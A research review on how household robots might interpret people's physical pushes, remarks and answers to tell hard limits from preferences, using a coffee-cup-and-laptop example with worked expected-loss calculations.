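The way people corrected the arm best predicted their goal, while the decline before a correction best predicted when they would step in. A robot that kept a separate set of values from each source did about as well as the best single method on both tests, even with people whose corrections it hadn't seen. Shuffling the values that preceded a push made the forecasts worse for five of the six models tested, which confirms that the order of events matters.

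The forecasting test was easier than the task a household robot would face, because every motion ended with a push and the robot was given the true goal. Even so, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.938 seconds. That is a large error at the desk, where an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 47 centimetres in that time, more than the width of most laptops.

The falling-value hypothesis also doesn't separate limits from preferences. If the owner has a preference about distance, the value should decline gradually as the cup approaches the laptop, whereas if she has a limit, it might decline only slightly and then drop sharply at the laptop's edge. Both patterns produce the same training data, because the pairs record only which of two moments is better, not by how much.

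### What people expect the robot to do

An owner who pushes before the cup reaches her laptop is acting on a prediction. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* includes such predictions in a model of limits. It assumes that each supervisor has their own idea of how sharply a vehicle can turn. From this follows V(x), a measure of how much room would be left if the vehicle, now in state x, did its best to avoid an obstacle. The supervisor steps in when V(x) falls to some margin m, give or take some noise:

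V(x) ~ N(m, σ²)

For any assumed turning ability, the best estimate of m is the average of V(x) at the moments the person intervened. The method tries several turning abilities and keeps the one that makes the observed interventions most probable.

The researchers collected 440 interventions from people watching simulated vehicles drive towards obstacles. In 397 of them, the vehicle could still have steered clear on its own. When the vehicles began turning at the margin learned for each person, the average number of needless interventions per trial fell from 12.54 to 7.31. Treating every obstacle as twice its real size reduced the average to 4.68, although the difference between the two methods wasn't significant. Timing therefore revealed something useful about people's margins, but enlarging every obstacle by the same factor worked at least as well. Because everyone's job was to prevent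 crashes, the researchers could assume a limit without having to detect it.

The robot at the desk can't easily tell the margin the owner wants from a mistaken expectation about how far the arm travels before stopping. If she pushes when the cup is 30 centimetres from the laptop, she may want 10 centimetres of clearance and think the arm needs 20 to stop, or she may equally want 25 and think it needs 5.

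Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ( Q(own action) − average Q(expected robot actions) − c )

Q is the long-run value of an action, and c is the effort of stepping in. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a broken jar is worse than a fallen one.

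This suggests that the timing of a push can reveal how much someone cares. As the cup approaches the laptop, the owner grows more certain that it will cross, and the more a crossing would bother her, the less certain she has to be before she pushes. But when she pushes also depends on her expectations and the effort of pushing. In the invented numbers below, the gap between the two Q values is the probability she assigns to a crossing multiplied by how bad it would be.

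| | Expected chance of crossing | How bad a crossing would be | Effort c | Probability of a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 0.25 | 8 | 2.5 | 31% |
| She cares twice as much | 0.25 | 16 | 2.5 | 93% |
| She trusts the arm less | 0.50 | 8 | 2.5 | 93% |
| The arm is easier to push | 0.25 | 8 | 0.5 | 93% |

If she pushes early, the robot can't tell which of these changes was the reason. To conclude anything about the laptop, it would need to know what she expected and how much effort the push took.

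MILE uses two neural networks, one for what the person would do and one for what they expect the robot to do, and trains both on the moments when the person stepped in and the moments when they didn't. In one experiment, a real arm learned to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of training with three supervised runs in each. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained to predict them directly, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. But people took over with a game controller, so the study doesn't show how well the model would predict physical pushes. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. They acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, so it is a poor fit for someone who waits for the robot to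 make a recoverable mistake before taking over.

### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people react to how things have been going for a while more than to a single bad action. Eight people supervised simulated arms in three tasks, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference model to estimate V, which is higher the closer the robot is to success. The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available, when people stepped in as when they didn't. What differed was the progress over the last k steps:

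V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

People tended to take over after the robot's progress had levelled off or turned negative. The researchers' model therefore gives one probability of an intervention when progress is below a threshold and another when it is above. They compared it on new data with a model that predicts interventions from single bad actions and one that predicts them at random, at the same rate as people actually intervened.

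| Model | Share of its predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is clearly the better predictor, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen. The single-action model followed the rule Luo and colleagues used for their simulated supervisors, so the comparison doesn't show how MILE would have done, but it does support Korkmaz and Bıyık's own worry about looking only at the current situation.

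The finding may not carry over to limits. The tasks involved lifting, moving and fitting objects, and people stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or getting nowhere. None of the tasks involved protecting something, such as a laptop. If a robot carries a cup smoothly over a laptop, a person might push it away, but a model based on stalls would predict no push because the robot is still making progress.

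The timing of a push could help the robot judge whether the owner is merely impatient. If the arm has been hovering near the laptop for several seconds, her push may only mean that she wants it to hurry up, and the robot should be slow to infer anything about the laptop. If she pushes while the arm is moving quickly towards its destination, impatience is a less likely explanation. The robot would still have to work out whether she was thinking of the laptop or her hand, and whether she had a limit or a preference.

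### People watch a good robot more closely

A robot's record also changes when people push it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang and colleagues gave half of their 60 participants an arm that would have succeeded without help in 75% of its attempts at sorting shapes, and the other half one that would have succeeded in 25%. The arm took short, predictable paths, legible ones that signalled its goal, or illegible ones that hid it. The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and correct it later. The opposite happened when the motion was predictable or legible:

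| | Robot that usually succeeded | Robot that usually failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before a correction, predictable motion | 13.48 s | 14.30 s |
| Average time before a correction, legible motion | 13.60 s | 14.79 s |
| Share of the path left at that point, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Share of the path left at that point, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
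| Failing attempts that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |

The last two rows give figures for the needless and missed corrections mentioned earlier, and cover all three kinds of motion. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the good robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the study had only ten people in each combination of record and motion. The timing analysis also treated each correction as independent, although many came from the same people, so it may make the results look more certain than they are.

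The finding still fits poorly with the simplest reading of MILE, in which people who expect fewer mistakes should wait longer. It is also a reason not to treat an early push as the sign of a limit. Suppose the owner has the same mild preference about her laptop all year, and the robot steadily gets better at its job. If she behaves like the people in this study, she will push earlier as the year goes on. A robot that took early pushes as evidence of a limit would conclude that she had become stricter about the laptop, when she had only come to expect more of the robot.

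Her silence would be hard to interpret too. People left about one in nine of the bad robot's failures uncorrected, even though they believed that it was learning from them and that its success would raise their pay. If the owner lets a clumsy robot carry a cup over her laptop, she may still have a hard limit and have expected the arm to turn away in time.

### Asking people why they stepped in

The timing studies also lack labels for limits and preferences, so they can't show whether people step in at a different moment for a limit than for a strong preference. Everyone in the shape-sorting experiments had the same goal, and the researchers didn't set up any situations where someone's hand was in the way.

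Research on driving offers a way to find out. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 commuters noted their reason each time they took over from a driver-assistance system. In an earlier study cited in that paper, researchers sorted the reasons themselves, using recordings from 14 drivers. Drivers' notes come from the people who made the decision, though people may later give neater reasons than they had at the time. The commuters also differed considerably in how they took over, so a robot would probably need to learn each person's habits.

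Researchers could ask people why they made each push on a robot arm and compare when the pushes began. The hidden-type model could then use the results as an additional likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of pushes that express limits start early, as do 40% of those that express preferences. An early push would then multiply the odds of a limit by 1.5. But if the robot's good record makes people push early more often for both reasons, raising the figures to 80% and 75%, an early push would multiply the odds by only 1.07. The robot would therefore need to account for how its record had affected the owner's timing before using that timing to interpret her push.

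## What words, scene changes and questions add

People can push a robot with the same force, direction and timing for different reasons, so many researchers look for a second source of evidence. The owner might say something while she pushes, move the laptop instead of the robot's arm, or answer a question. Any of these can rule out explanations that the push alone can't, but they don't all help the robot tell a hard limit from a preference.

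### Adding a remark to the push

*QuickLAP* combines a push with what the person says at the same time. It extends the push-only update, which changes each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the remark and the feature changes, then answers two prompts. The first answer is a mask that marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. The second gives each feature a proposed weight change, μ, and a confidence, m, between 0 and 1.

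The researchers treat μ as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, its variance is

σ² = k²(1 − m)² / m²

where k is a scale the designer chooses. A confident answer therefore has little noise and an unconfident one has a lot. The mask changes the prior, which holds the weights of irrelevant features almost fixed and lets the others move. Applying Bayes' rule to the push and the remark together gives, for each relevant feature,

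θ̂_new = θ̂_old + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/α + 1)

The change is a weighted average of αΔΦ, which the push alone would have produced, and μ, which the words suggest. The more confident the language model is, the closer the average is to μ.

In the earlier desk example, the owner's push cut the time above the laptop by 0.6 seconds and added 0.4 seconds near the edge of the desk. With α and k both set to 1, the push alone would change the laptop weight by −0.6 and the edge weight by +0.4. Suppose she also says "Keep away from my laptop", and the language model marks only the laptop as relevant and proposes changing its weight by −3, with a confidence of 0.9. The laptop weight then changes by −2.97, enough to send the arm behind the laptop, and the edge weight doesn't change. If she said only "Careful!" and the confidence were 0.2, the laptop weight would change by −0.74, and the next cup would still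 go over the keyboard.

The researchers first tested this on a simulated arm that had to carry a block past an obstacle. A program supplied the corrections, along with six remarks that ranged from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!". The table shows how far the learned weights were from the true ones, after scaling both to the same length.

| What changed the weights | Error |
|---|---|
| The push | 0.102 |
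| The push, but only for features the remark was about | 0.100 |
| The push and the language model's proposed changes | 0.044 |
| The proposed changes alone | 0.043 |

Knowing which features the remark was about barely helped here. Nearly all the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how much each weight should change. In the last row, the language model's prompt still included the feature changes that the push had caused, so the result doesn't mean that words can replace the push. When the researchers withheld those changes, the error rose substantially, because nobody can tell from "Careful!" alone what to avoid.

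In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in all directions, while explaining their corrections aloud. Both versions that used language again learned more accurate weights than the version that used only the physical correction.

In the larger study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and pedals to teach a simulated car. This time, combining language with physical corrections gave a significantly lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) or physical corrections alone (p = 0.040), and participants preferred it to both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features, so the physical correction mattered more than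 it had in the simulations. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the combined update kept the car from learning the wrong lesson.

Nobody in either study pushed a real robot, and the researchers had shown every participant the behaviour to teach. The system also took about three to six seconds to record a remark, transcribe it and query the language model. An arm moving toward a laptop has to yield to a push long before that, so the words can only affect what it does afterwards.

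### What happens to the word "never"

In *QuickLAP*, "Never carry anything over my laptop" still becomes a finite weight. The prompt specifies a weight change no larger than 6, and the software then caps it at five times the change in the feature to keep learning stable. The push in the example changed the feature by 0.6, so no choice of words could take the laptop weight past −3. On a desk covered in books, the arm would still go over the keyboard, as it did after learning from pushes alone. If the owner says "never" but moves the arm so little that the feature changes by only 0.1, the words can add at most 0.5 to the penalty.

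Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, instead built a system that turns every restriction a person describes into a region that a wheeled robot may not enter, however long the detour. An object detector that accepts free-form descriptions finds the named object in the camera image and draws a box around it, and the software projects the box onto the floor. A safety filter then works out the positions from which the robot could no longer avoid the region, and overrides the planner before the robot reaches one.

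Wording also strongly affects this system. When the researchers asked a simulated robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, the forbidden region covered 0.83 times the correct area. When they called the same place an "exercise station", the region covered 4.04 times the correct area, which was most of the room. The system doesn't use physical corrections. It also has no way to store a mild wish, so "I'd rather you didn't drive on the rug" would presumably put the rug off limits.

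The two systems treat "never" and "I'd rather not" alike because each can store only one kind of wish. A robot that could store both might use the words as evidence of which kind a push expresses. In the hidden-type example, the probabilities after one firm push were 39% for a limit, 32% for a preference and 29% for a momentary reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner says "never" with 60% of the pushes that express limits, 15% of those that express preferences and 2% of momentary reactions. Hearing it would raise the probability of a limit to 81%, compared with 63% after a second push. But people exaggerate, and if she says "never" with 40% of the pushes that express preferences, the probability of a limit rises only to 64%. "Ow, my hand!" would be harder to misread, and it would keep the robot from learning any rule about the laptop.

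A remark can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a text-based agent that treats a person's correction as a hypothesis until its observations or a check confirm or contradict it. This makes sense for factual claims, such as the owner saying that the cup has a lid, because the robot can look. But it can't check "never" with a camera, because that claim is about what she would tolerate.

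### Passing corrections to a language model

The robot can also produce the words itself. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, Zhang and colleagues add a written record of each physical correction to the prompt of a kitchen robot's language model. The software writes the record by matching the corrected motion to the closest entry in a list of actions and objects, such as placing something on the stove.

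To test whether the language model would use these records, the researchers described a situation in which someone had already corrected the robot. The model chose the corrected action in all 20 trials when the correction had just happened, in 17 after five or ten more steps, and in 16 after fifteen. That is good enough for a cooking assistant that people can correct again, but it would be a poor way to remember a limit, because the robot would break it in one trial out of five after fifteen steps.

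The list also mainly describes where things should go. The laptop's owner objects only to the cup's path, not to its destination. If she pushes the arm sideways, the closest match on the list might be moving to a notebook that happens to lie in that direction. The language model would then receive a clear but wrong description of what she wanted.

A more recent system passes on much more about the correction. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, a person takes control of the arm when it is about to fail and describes the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, receives the description and the movements of the relevant objects. It writes a small program of the form

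cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 in situations where the correction applies and 0 elsewhere. The correction cost measures how far the robot is from doing what the person asked, and λ sets the weight given to progress on the task. The software accepts the program only if the cost in the recording is higher just before the person took over than during the correction. Otherwise, the model must revise the program.

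A gate that is 1 only when the robot is carrying an open cup near a laptop could stop it from applying the laptop rule to a dry sponge. In one test, Bahety and colleagues corrected the robot once about the steam handle of a coffee machine, then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes. It detected the danger and avoided the handle every time. But the method doesn't represent physical properties the robot can't observe, so it could fail with a full mug that looks empty.

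It doesn't create limits either. When a gate is active, the robot generates several possible motions, predicts a score for each and takes the best one. If they all cross the laptop, the robot still carries the cup over it. The people in these tests also took over the robot's controls instead of pushing the arm, so the robot didn't have to infer when a correction had begun.

A verbal correction doesn't always include a reason. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a typical correction is "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s", which the software adds to the robot's movements during that fifth of a second. A robot would learn about as much from this sentence as from a push, and no more about the person's purpose.

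### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Moving the arm changes several features at once, so Ngui and colleagues propose that the owner change the scene instead. The robot replays the same path while she moves objects until she finds the path acceptable. The path's length, speed and posture stay the same, so only the objects she moved can explain why she prefers the new scene.

The FERRET method learns from both kinds of correction. It turns each correction into a sequence of scenes ordered from bad to good, which trains a neural network the same way the feature traces described earlier do. The network's inputs include each object's type and the gripper's position relative to it, so the network can learn that laptops matter and cups don't.

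In the test with a cup beside the laptop, all four models failed when the examples moved the robot. When the examples moved the laptop and left the cup in place, one model, which was given hand-designed descriptions of how the gripper related to each object, learned a feature close to the correct one. Two others, which were more flexible, marked too wide an area as bad, and the older feature-trace method couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all.

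Ngui and colleagues generated all the examples themselves and ran no user study, so the result shows that scene edits contain the missing information but doesn't show that people would think to make them. Someone who sees coffee approaching her laptop may well move the laptop, but she may also move it because she has a meeting. Outside a teaching session, the robot would have to work out why she moved it. The researchers collect edits in extended reality, where people move virtual objects around a virtual robot, so the robot doesn't have to carry a real cup over a real laptop several times.

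Scene edits show which object a person cares about better than they show how firmly the person feels about it. On a desk with free space, sliding the laptop out of the way takes almost no effort, so its owner would do it whether she had a hard limit or only a preference. The researchers suggest that edits which stop where the motion becomes acceptable could show how strong a preference is, but they leave this to future work. It would be more informative to see whether she still moved the laptop if she had to unplug three cables to do it.

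### Offering people a reason to break their own rules

Even an explicit rule may be less strict than it sounds. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules on a map for a robot that moved materials around a simulated factory. They could mark one-way and two-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and drew between 10 and 38 rules each. The robot then showed them pairs of routes. One was the best route they had approved so far, which at first obeyed their rules as far as possible. The other was an alternative, usually a faster one that broke some rules. The screen listed how long each route took and which prohibitions it violated.

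The method scores a route by its travel time plus a penalty for each broken rule:

C(P) = t(P) + w₁φ₁(P) + … + w_dφ_d(P)

where φ counts how many segments of the route break a rule, and w is the time saving that would make one such violation acceptable. (Using a road in the right direction earns a reward, so its weight is negative.) At first, each prohibition has a penalty equal to the time needed to travel every segment of the map, so no detour is long enough to justify breaking it. Each choice then narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose the owner of the laptop had to choose between two routes, one of which spent a second above it and saved 6 seconds. If she took the faster route, her penalty for that second would be at most 6. If she refused, it would be at least 6.

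This directly tests whether a stated rule is hard, because it gives people something to gain by breaking it. All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and on average participants accepted 44% of the alternatives they saw. After at most 20 choices, the robot's performance on its tasks had improved by 14% on average. Its routes initially took 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules, and 1.55 times as long after the choices.

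The number of participants who accepted an alternative doesn't show that almost nobody has hard limits. It includes anyone who gave up one speed limit but defended every other rule. Some of the alternatives only used the roads less, which broke no prohibition. Wilde and colleagues had also introduced the rules as a way to "guide the robot's behavior", which does little to suggest that they are absolute. People might have been stricter about a rule that protected their own laptop.

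Refusals are also ambiguous. Some participants said they had rejected a route because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, although they would have accepted a route that broke only the minor one. The robot couldn't infer this from the refusal. To find out whether the laptop rule is hard, it should offer a route that breaks only that rule. For 4 of the 31 participants, no set of weights could explain all their choices, so even careful answers on a screen don't always fit the model.

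Participants used a map and never pushed anything, so the study can't show what pushes mean. It does suggest that a household robot could sensibly treat a new rule as strict at first, then relax it if the owner accepts a specific exception. The robots that learn weights from pushes instead start with no penalty and raise it only when someone objects.

### One question for the owner

The robot could also ask, but an obvious question may not help. An owner with a hard limit and one with a preference would both say yes to "Should I keep away from the laptop?"

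| Question | Limit | Preference | Momentary reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I keep away from the laptop? | Yes | Yes | Not especially |
| Was I about to hit your hand? | No | No | Yes |
| If there's no way round, may I carry the cup over the laptop? | No, leave it | If you must | Yes |

The third question is the best of these if the robot will go round the laptop whenever it easily can. The answer doesn't distinguish a preference from a momentary reaction, but on a clear desk, confusing the two only makes the robot's path slightly longer. It would be better still to include the trade-off, as Wilde and colleagues did: "The books are in the way. Shall I carry your coffee over the laptop, or leave it here until you've moved them?" People who state a strict rule in the abstract may relax it when they see what they would have to give up.

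Asking has a price too. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, compare it with acting on the robot's best guess. They studied robots that had failed at a task and needed the cause, but the same calculation works for a push. In their default setting, the right action costs 1 and a wrong one adds 10. A question costs 3 for the interruption, and the answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, the expected costs are

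acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p
asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking is the better choice when p is below about 0.59. The next table applies this comparison to the probabilities from the hidden-type example, in which a limit was the most likely explanation after each push. The last column doubles the penalty for asking to 6, as might be appropriate when the owner is on the phone.

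| | Best guess is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of asking during a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one push | 39% | 7.1 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| After two pushes | 63% | 4.7 | 5.1 | 8.1 |

The robot should ask after the first push unless the person is busy. After the second, it has enough information that asking is no longer quite worth the interruption. Both recommendations assume that every misinterpretation does equal harm, but a wet keyboard is worse than a needless detour.

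They also assume that the robot has to settle the matter now, which isn't true when the desk is clear. Going behind the laptop takes 6 seconds instead of 4, and it is the right choice whether the owner has a hard limit or a preference of the strength she taught the robot. If she was only protecting her hand, the detour wastes 2 seconds. An answer could save no more than that, so the robot should take the detour without asking. A question becomes useful once the books block the detour, and the robot can ask it then, before it picks up the cup.

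*PACT* (2026) proposes a simpler score for robots that ask for clarification. It divides the share of occasions on which the robot helped correctly by 1 plus the average number of questions per occasion. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, one that asks one question every time and is right 90% of the time scores 0.45, and one that asks one question every five occasions and is right 80% of the time scores 0.67. The score penalizes a question about spilling coffee on a laptop as much as one about which mug to use.

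Current models are not good at deciding when to ask. Pathak and Krishna let six open vision-language models choose whether to ask a question, and raised the stated penalty for asking from 1 to 10. None of the models adjusted how often it asked as the penalty required, and some asked every time. When the models diagnosed failures from camera images, their stated confidence was also unrelated to whether they were right. These were fairly small models on a different task, but the result raises a concern about *QuickLAP*, which uses a language model's stated confidence to set how much its output counts. *QuickLAP* acknowledges assuming that this confidence is reasonably accurate.

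The models were also poor at choosing what to ask. The two that Pathak and Krishna examined most closely never asked an open question such as "What went wrong?" and mostly asked about the cause they already favoured. A robot that did this after its owner pushed it away from her laptop would ask whether she wanted more room around it. If she said yes, the robot still wouldn't know whether this was a preference or a hard limit.

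The robot may also misunderstand the answer. In these tests, a program played the human and replied in the same words as the list of possible causes. When it described the same cause in everyday language, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. An owner is more likely to say "No, that's got my thesis on it" than to choose between "limit" and "preference", so the robot should probably repeat the rule back to her before storing it.

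## What each misreading costs

If the owner is on the phone, or her answer leaves the matter open, the robot still has to do something with the next cup. It then acts on a reading that may be wrong. With three possible meanings, it can be wrong in six ways:

| What she meant | What the robot stored | What happens at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Preference | Books lengthen the detour, the coffee is late, and the robot trades the limit away and crosses the keyboard |
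| Limit | Nothing | It carries the next cup over the laptop, even on a clear desk |
| Preference | Limit | It refuses a route she would have accepted, and may not bring the coffee at all |
| Preference | Nothing | She has to push the arm aside every day |
| Momentary reaction | Limit | It never again crosses the spot where her hand was |
| Momentary reaction | Preference | It goes on taking slightly longer routes for no reason |

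If the robot forgets a preference, she finds out the next day, when she has to push again. She finds out about a forgotten limit the same way, provided she is at the desk before the cup gets there. A false limit can go unnoticed for months, because on a clear desk the robot does nothing she would object to. A limit stored as a weight is just as hard to notice until the day the robot breaks it. The robot can't rely on later pushes to correct all these mistakes, so it has to consider in advance which one would do the least harm.

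### The least costly mistake

Suppose the owner has pushed the arm once, firmly. Using Bayes' rule as before, the robot assigns a probability of 0.39 to a limit, 0.32 to a preference and 0.29 to a momentary reaction. The table gives an invented loss for each robot response under each meaning of the push.

| Response | She has a limit | She has a preference | It was momentary | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
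| Enforce a limit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Adjust a weight | 20 | 0 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Forget the push | 50 | 3 | 0 | 20.5 |

Misreading a real limit can do serious damage, because spilled coffee can ruin a laptop. Forgetting the correction is worse than only adjusting a weight, because a robot that forgets will cross the keyboard on its next trip, while one that adjusts a weight will cross it only when the desk is crowded. A false limit mostly wastes time on detours. The waste is greater if the push was meant only for that moment, because the later detours then benefit no one.

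The robot calculates the expected loss by multiplying each loss by the probability of that meaning and adding the results. For enforcing a limit, this gives 0.39 × 0 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.29 × 4 = 1.8. The robot should therefore treat the push as a limit, even though there is a 61% chance that it wasn't one.

A limit is also the most likely meaning here, so a robot that always acts on the most likely meaning would also enforce a limit. The two rules can lead to different actions, as in the earlier variant where people with preferences push just as firmly as people with limits. After two pushes in that variant, the robot gave a preference a 62% probability and a limit 37%. The expected loss is 7.4 for treating the correction as a preference and about 1.3 for enforcing a limit.

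If the robot can rule out a momentary reaction and the probability of a limit is p, enforcing the limit loses 2(1 − p) on average and adjusting a weight loses 20p. Enforcing is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

These results don't depend heavily on the exact losses. With the original probabilities, enforcing a limit has a lower expected loss than adjusting a weight as long as the loss from a traded-away limit is above 3.9, which is about the loss from a false ban. But the ranking can change if the losses are much smaller or the probabilities are different. If the laptop is old and the owner is about to recycle it, the losses of 20 and 50 might fall to 2 and 5, and adjusting a weight would be best, with an expected loss of 1.1. If she shouts "Ow, my hand!", the probabilities might become 2%, 5% and 93%. Forgetting the push would then be best, with an expected loss of 1.2, compared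 with 1.3 for adjusting a weight and 3.8 for enforcing a limit.

### When the wrong response makes things worse

The losses above are made up, but researchers have measured how often a wrong reading leads to a harmful response in a related decision, whether a robot has hit someone or trapped them. Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, studied a robot with three jointed legs carrying one platform. If a leg or the platform strikes a person, the robot should back away along the line of the force. If a hand is caught between the two halves of a leg, the robot should open that leg. When it confuses the two, it may close the leg on the hand or press harder against the person it has hit.

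The robot also had a third response, in which its motors compensate only for gravity, so it gives way when pushed. This isn't the best response to either kind of contact, but the researchers consider it safe for both, and the robot only has to detect contact, not which kind it is.

The researchers recorded 80,000 samples of contacts in three poses of the robot. Each pose had three trapping cases and seven collisions, one with each half-leg and one with the platform. They trained a neural network to classify the contacts from the estimated external force and tested it in poses it had not trained on. They then varied the confidence threshold below which the robot would give way instead of acting on the classification. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a threshold of 50% is the same as having no fallback.

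| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Trapping taken for a collision: response would increase the force | 15% | 3% |
| Collision taken for trapping: response would increase the force | 78% | 21% |
| Trapping correctly recognized: robot gives way anyway | 0% | 28% |
| Collision correctly recognized: robot gives way anyway | 0% | 16% |

The first two rows are shares of the network's mistakes, not of all contacts. The network, which came from an earlier study, *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023), missed about 20% of trapping cases and 15% of collisions. Multiplying those rates by the shares in the table suggests that harmful responses would fall from roughly 3% to 0.6% of all trapping cases, and from 12% to 3% of all collisions.

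This is good evidence for having a fallback, with some reservations. The researchers calculated the rates from recorded contacts by checking whether each wrong response would have raised the force. Even at a threshold of 99%, a fifth of the collisions that the network misclassified as trapping would still have led to a harmful response, because the network's confidence in the wrong answer was so high. A household robot could make the same kind of mistake if it classified a trapped hand as a bump with 99% confidence. The researchers also used one threshold for both classifications, although one mistake was five times as likely to do harm as the other. An expected-loss rule would require more confidence before opening a leg than before backing away.

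*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the system, with a fallback that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The robot starts its chosen response when the estimated force passes one threshold. If the force then passes a second, higher threshold, the robot assumes that the response is doing harm and gives way. This can catch a mistake the network makes with high confidence, but only after the force has risen. In 72 trials at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot ended every contact within 300 milliseconds and kept the force below the limits in the technical specification for collaborative robots. The robot was touching a fixed pylon, not a person. The trials also tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the fallback contributed.

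At the desk, the similar fallback is to keep the cup away from the laptop for now, which would not be disastrous whatever the person meant by the push. But a household robot may enforce that limit for years, while the parallel robot gives way only for a moment.

### How false limits add up

The expected-loss table counts each loss once. Suppose instead that a false limit causes a loss of 2 or 4 every day that books cover the desk, while a robot that mistakes a real limit for a preference ruins the laptop only once, because the owner then makes the rule unmistakable. Enforcing a limit then has an expected loss of 1.8 per crowded day, while adjusting a weight has an expected loss of 7.8 once plus 0.29 per crowded day. Enforcing the limit has the lower total after five crowded days (9.0 against 9.3) but the higher total after six (10.8 against 9.5), so the same push can justify a temporary limit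 but not a permanent one.

False limits also do more harm as they accumulate. If 61% of the limits that the robot imposes after one push are false, a robot that people have pushed at ten places around the desk has probably closed six of them unnecessarily. The first false limit only forces a short detour, but the last may block the only remaining route to the desk, so the robot can no longer bring the owner coffee there.

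Constraints learned from a single task also tend to forbid too much, as earlier methods did when they banned everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the common practice of training simulated robots to keep their behaviour varied. The robot then visits every place it can reach at least occasionally, so the algorithm tends to forbid all the places the expert didn't visit. A robot that learns from pushes faces a similar imbalance, because people push it when it goes somewhere they dislike and usually do nothing when it goes somewhere they accept.

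*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) measures how much extra effort a robot uses when it is too cautious. According to the paper, in most realistic settings a robot that obeys every constraint consistent with its evidence will have no feasible plan. In one simulated test, a drone had to cross a maze after five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but little about their size. A planner that avoided everything that might be an obstacle used 6.29 units of control effort. An optimistic planner, which explored a likely dead end, used 5.51. The paper's own planner, which weighed the probabilities, used 1.28.

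The opposite policy is to forbid only what must be forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* describes a method that learns a guaranteed subset of the true constraint, so under its assumptions it never bans anything harmless. But a robot that avoided only those areas could violate the rest of the constraint. Chou and colleagues tested a planner of this kind on a drone carrying an uncertain weight past an uncertain obstacle. It broke the true constraints 9.10 times per run on average, compared with 0.54 for their own method.

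### Limits the robot can take back

The planner that did best in these tests treats every learned limit as provisional. It first finds all the constraints that could explain the demonstrations and gives each a probability. It then looks for the most efficient path whose chance of breaking no constraint is above a chosen level. It can also look for the safest path, so the robot has a plan even when no path satisfies every possible constraint. As the robot moves, it uses its sensors to rule out some constraints and plans again with the rest.

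Another version chooses the path with the lowest travel time divided by its probability of being safe. With a 39% chance that the space above the laptop is off limits, the 4-second straight path scores 4 ÷ 0.61 = 6.6 and the 6-second path behind the laptop scores 6, so the robot goes behind. If books in the way lengthen that path to 12 seconds, the robot goes straight over the laptop. This version suits a drone that can stop at an obstacle and try another path, but the formula doesn't include how much damage violating a limit would do.

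The robots in these tests could also discover the real limits by sensing them. In another test, an arm bumped into a box that none of its hypotheses contained, added a second obstacle to its model and planned a wider path. A range sensor can't detect a limit that exists only in the owner's mind, so the robot might discover that limit only by spilling coffee on the keyboard.

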